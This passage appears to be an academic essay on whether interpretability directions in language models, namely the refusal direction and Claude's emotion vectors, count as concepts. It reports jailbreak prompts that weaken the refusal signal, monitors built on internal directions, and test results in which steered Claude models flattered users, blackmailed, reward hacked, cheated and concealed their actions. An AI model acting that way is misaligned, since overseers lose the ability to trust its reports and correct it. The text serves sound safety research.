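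Arditi and colleagues found the direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. They used "refusal direction" as a description of what the vector does, and did not conclude that it was the model's concept of a harmful request. They said that it might represent harm or danger, or something with no simple description.

Their data could not settle the matter because well-trained models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones. Suppose that harmfulness adds a vector a to the activations and the decision to refuse adds a vector r. The difference between the two averages is then

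v = a + r

Suppose also that later layers use r to produce the refusal and do not use a. Adding v still makes the model refuse because of r, although the experiment looks like proof that v represents harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues' selection method made r the more likely component, because they chose the layer and token position where intervention controlled refusal best.

Separating harmfulness from refusal requires harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used both in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared the activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token before the reply, which comes after some fixed text that marks the end of the user's turn. At the end of the request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, but just before the reply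 they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

Zhao and colleagues then derived a direction from each position and steered the model with both. To test whether steering changed the model's judgment as well as its reply, they asked it whether a request was harmful. They worded the question so that an agreeable answer meant the request was harmful and an answer that began like a refusal meant it was not. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to produce the agreeable answer for a harmless request, whereas steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the judgment. If the two directions had represented the same thing, they should have moved the answer the same way.

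This matters when such directions are used for monitoring. Zhao and colleagues found that some prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. A monitor on the harmfulness direction could still detect these prompts, which a monitor on the refusal direction would miss.

The refusal direction is a feature in the sense that it is internal to the model and strongly affects the output. It also seems to work across languages, since Xinpeng Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that a direction extracted from English requests controlled refusals in other languages. But we would expect this invariance equally whether the direction represented a concept of harm or a command to refuse.

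The direction has not been shown to be a concept of refusal either. A model with that concept should use it when processing a story in which a guest declines an invitation, or when predicting whether a bank will turn down a loan, even though the model itself is not refusing anything. The direction might be active in those cases, but Arditi and colleagues tested only the model's own refusals, so their experiments don't establish whether the direction represents refusal or only causes it.

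The harmfulness direction is the better candidate for a concept, because it affects both the decision to refuse and the answer to a question about harm. It may still be confounded with vocabulary, though, since harmful requests mention weapons and drugs more often than harmless ones do. The harmless requests that models refuse are some evidence against this, because many of them contain alarming words and their activations still tended to group with those of other harmless requests. A stricter test would keep the request the same and change only what the user says it is for.

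### How Anthropic obtained emotion vectors

In 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Barenholtz (2026) describes the procedure in *World Properties without World Models*. Claude wrote short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. It wrote 12 stories for each combination of an emotion and one of 100 topics, which would make 205,200 stories. Claude was instructed not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through actions, sensations, dialogue and circumstances.

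Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the activations from the fiftieth token of each story onwards and computed a vector for each emotion e:

v = P(μₑ − μ₀)

Here μₑ is the average over stories about e, and μ₀ is the average over stories about the other emotions. P removes the main directions along which neutral dialogues vary, which together account for half of that variation. The resulting vectors for similar emotions are close together, and their main axes roughly match valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal, the two axes psychologists use to describe emotions.

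The ban on emotion words was meant to ensure that the vectors represent emotions and not vocabulary. Barenholtz tested whether the ban is enough. He replaced the language model with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words it tends to occur with. He represented each story by the average of its word vectors, which discards word order and involves no network processing the story. Anthropic had not released its stories, so he used 709 stories covering 12 emotions that another researcher had generated with the same instructions and an openly available model.

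On topics held out from fitting, the averaged word vectors assigned 41 to 51 per cent of stories to the right emotion, depending on the set of embeddings. Always guessing the most common emotion would have been right 11 per cent of the time. A direction computed from the emotion's name alone, without any stories, was right for 28 to 33 per cent. Word vectors can do this because the stories are full of words that occur near the emotion's name in other texts. One of Anthropic's stories for "desperate", for example, does not contain the word but describes a man who faces arrest, has no job and has lost his wife.

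A model needs no concept of emotion to do what averages of fixed word vectors can do. Success on stories that do not name the emotion is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Barenholtz does not conclude that Claude's vectors are only about vocabulary, and his comparison could not show that, because he used different stories and never measured Claude on them.

### Responses that word averages cannot explain

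Anthropic's study also includes scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same. In one, a user reports having taken a painkiller, and the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the dose becomes more dangerous. The words around the number are identical, so their associations cannot explain the rise. Large numbers might raise the activation by themselves, but scenarios in which a larger number is good news, such as a family's remaining savings, could test for that.

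*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that Claude has separate representations for the emotion of the person speaking and that of the other person in a conversation, and that the directions for the present speaker overlap with those from the third-person stories. A word average could not produce this finding either, because, like the sum of directions for John, Mary and loving, it does not record who feels what. To record that, a model has to connect the emotion with a person, which is the kind of combination the Generality Constraint requires.

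In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, a critique of how Anthropic interprets the vectors, Peiris (2026) writes that they also respond to the emotion relevant to a fictional character, the user or Claude itself. They follow whichever emotion matters at that point in the text rather than a lasting mood. This is good evidence of reuse, because a story about a stranger and a conversation about the user's own problems are quite different tasks.

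Steering with the vectors changed Claude's preferences and how often it flattered users or resorted to blackmail in test scenarios. It also changed how often Claude reward hacked, or passed a test by a trick without doing the task. Strengthening "desperate" made reward hacking more common without any visible desperation in Claude's text. Weakening "calm" also made it more common, but the text was agitated, with words in capitals and open statements of the intention to cheat.

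### Emotions or situations

Peiris proposes that the vectors track how Claude represents a situation, including how few options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector fitted to stories about desperation would partly align with the representation of having few options. Steering with that vector would then work by changing how Claude represents the situation.

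Part of her evidence comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's safety testing. The "desperate" vector rose when Mythos Preview was failing at a task and fell once the model found a way forward, even by cheating. In other tests, vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, and those for negative emotions made them less likely. A vector for a perfectionist personality had the same restraining effect as one for paranoia, although perfectionism is not an emotion.

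Peiris thinks that one mechanism, completing whatever pattern fits the situation, explains all this better than a list of emotions with different effects. The evidence favours caution, but several of her arguments do not establish her view. Paranoia and perfectionism could both make a model careful for different reasons, just as fatigue and fog both make drivers slow down. She argues that if desperation caused the cheating, strengthening it should have produced visibly desperate text, but people who cheat out of desperation often hide it. She also finds it anomalous for a model to show "satisfied" activations after an incorrect proof, but anyone who believes they have finished a proof can be satisfied with it, even if it is wrong.

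She asks Anthropic to run the emotion vectors on episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. The system card analyses these episodes with SAE latents for concealment and strategic manipulation, but does not report the emotion vectors. If the vectors were flat there, a monitor based on emotions would miss some of the behaviour that matters most. This test is a useful check on the monitor, but it would not show what the vectors represent, because a vector could represent desperation very well and still be inactive while a model calmly conceals its actions.

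Finding out what the vectors represent requires texts in which the emotion doesn't match the situation. A surgeon with one option left in an emergency may be calm, and a child may be desperate about a lost sticker. If the "desperate" vector is active for the surgeon but not the child, Peiris is right that it represents the situation. If it is active for the child but not the surgeon, it represents the emotion. The original stories were poorly suited to this test because a writer who is not allowed to name an emotion has to show it through circumstances that usually cause it.

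Steering with personality vectors and with emotion vectors had similar effects on destructive actions, so an effect on behaviour does not by itself indicate that a vector represents an emotion. The "desperate" vector does reasonably well on the test of reuse, since one could have predicted that it would encourage cheating on an impossible task. It seems harder to have predicted that positive emotions would make a model more destructive.

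### Representing an emotion and feeling it

Whether Claude feels anything is a separate question. A novelist can represent a character's grief accurately while feeling cheerful, so evidence that Claude represents emotion concepts is not evidence that it feels emotions. An infant can be frightened without a concept of fear, so evidence that Claude lacks such concepts would not show that it feels nothing. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion, and they do not claim that Claude has subjective experience.

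Critics dispute even the functional claim. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that emotions in animals and people reorganise processing by narrowing attention, speeding up decisions and shifting motivation. It holds that Claude's vectors do none of this, and that Anthropic has shown only that the model represents emotional concepts. Steering seems to have some effect on what Claude prefers, so the paper may go too far in denying a shift in motivation, but a change in preference under steering is much less than a change in attention and motivation together.

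The same critique points out that the brain activity that goes with an emotion varies between people and between occasions, whereas Claude's vectors are consistent. This gives some reason to doubt that Claude has emotions. But the consistency supports calling the vectors concepts, because the invariance condition requires a representation of fear to stay the same across occasions.

### The three labels against the conditions

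The table applies the six conditions to the general truth direction, the refusal direction and Claude's emotion vectors. Its last row gives the strongest word the published evidence supports for each. Calling the truth direction a "concept" would also require evidence that changing whether a model represents a statement as true changes what it infers from that statement. For example, if a model came to treat "Chicago is in Canada" as true, it should also expect people there to pay in Canadian dollars.

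| Condition | Truth | Refusal | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Distinct from probability; not separated from common belief | Distinct from harmfulness; unknown for refusals by others | Not separated from the situations that cause emotions |
| Coverage | Good on simple facts, including negated ones; doubtful on unusual wording | Good on ordinary refusals in 13 models | Broad, with 171 emotions, but mostly in stories written for the purpose |
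| Invariance | Holds across topics and in German; can fail when style or context changes | Holds across languages | Holds for characters, users and Claude itself |
| Causal use | Shown for judgments of true and false | Shown in both directions | Shown by steering; the effect within the normal range is less clear |
| Reuse in new combinations | Detects some lies; effect on further inferences untested | Not shown; hardly affects judgments of harm | Partly shown, since the emotion combines with different people |
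| Standard of error | Unsettled while common belief remains a rival reading | Partial: training aims at harmful requests, so refusing a harmless one is a mistake | None yet that distinguishes emotion from situation |
| Word supported | Direction, and feature for simple facts | Feature that controls the model's own refusals | Feature, with "concept" a reasonable hypothesis |
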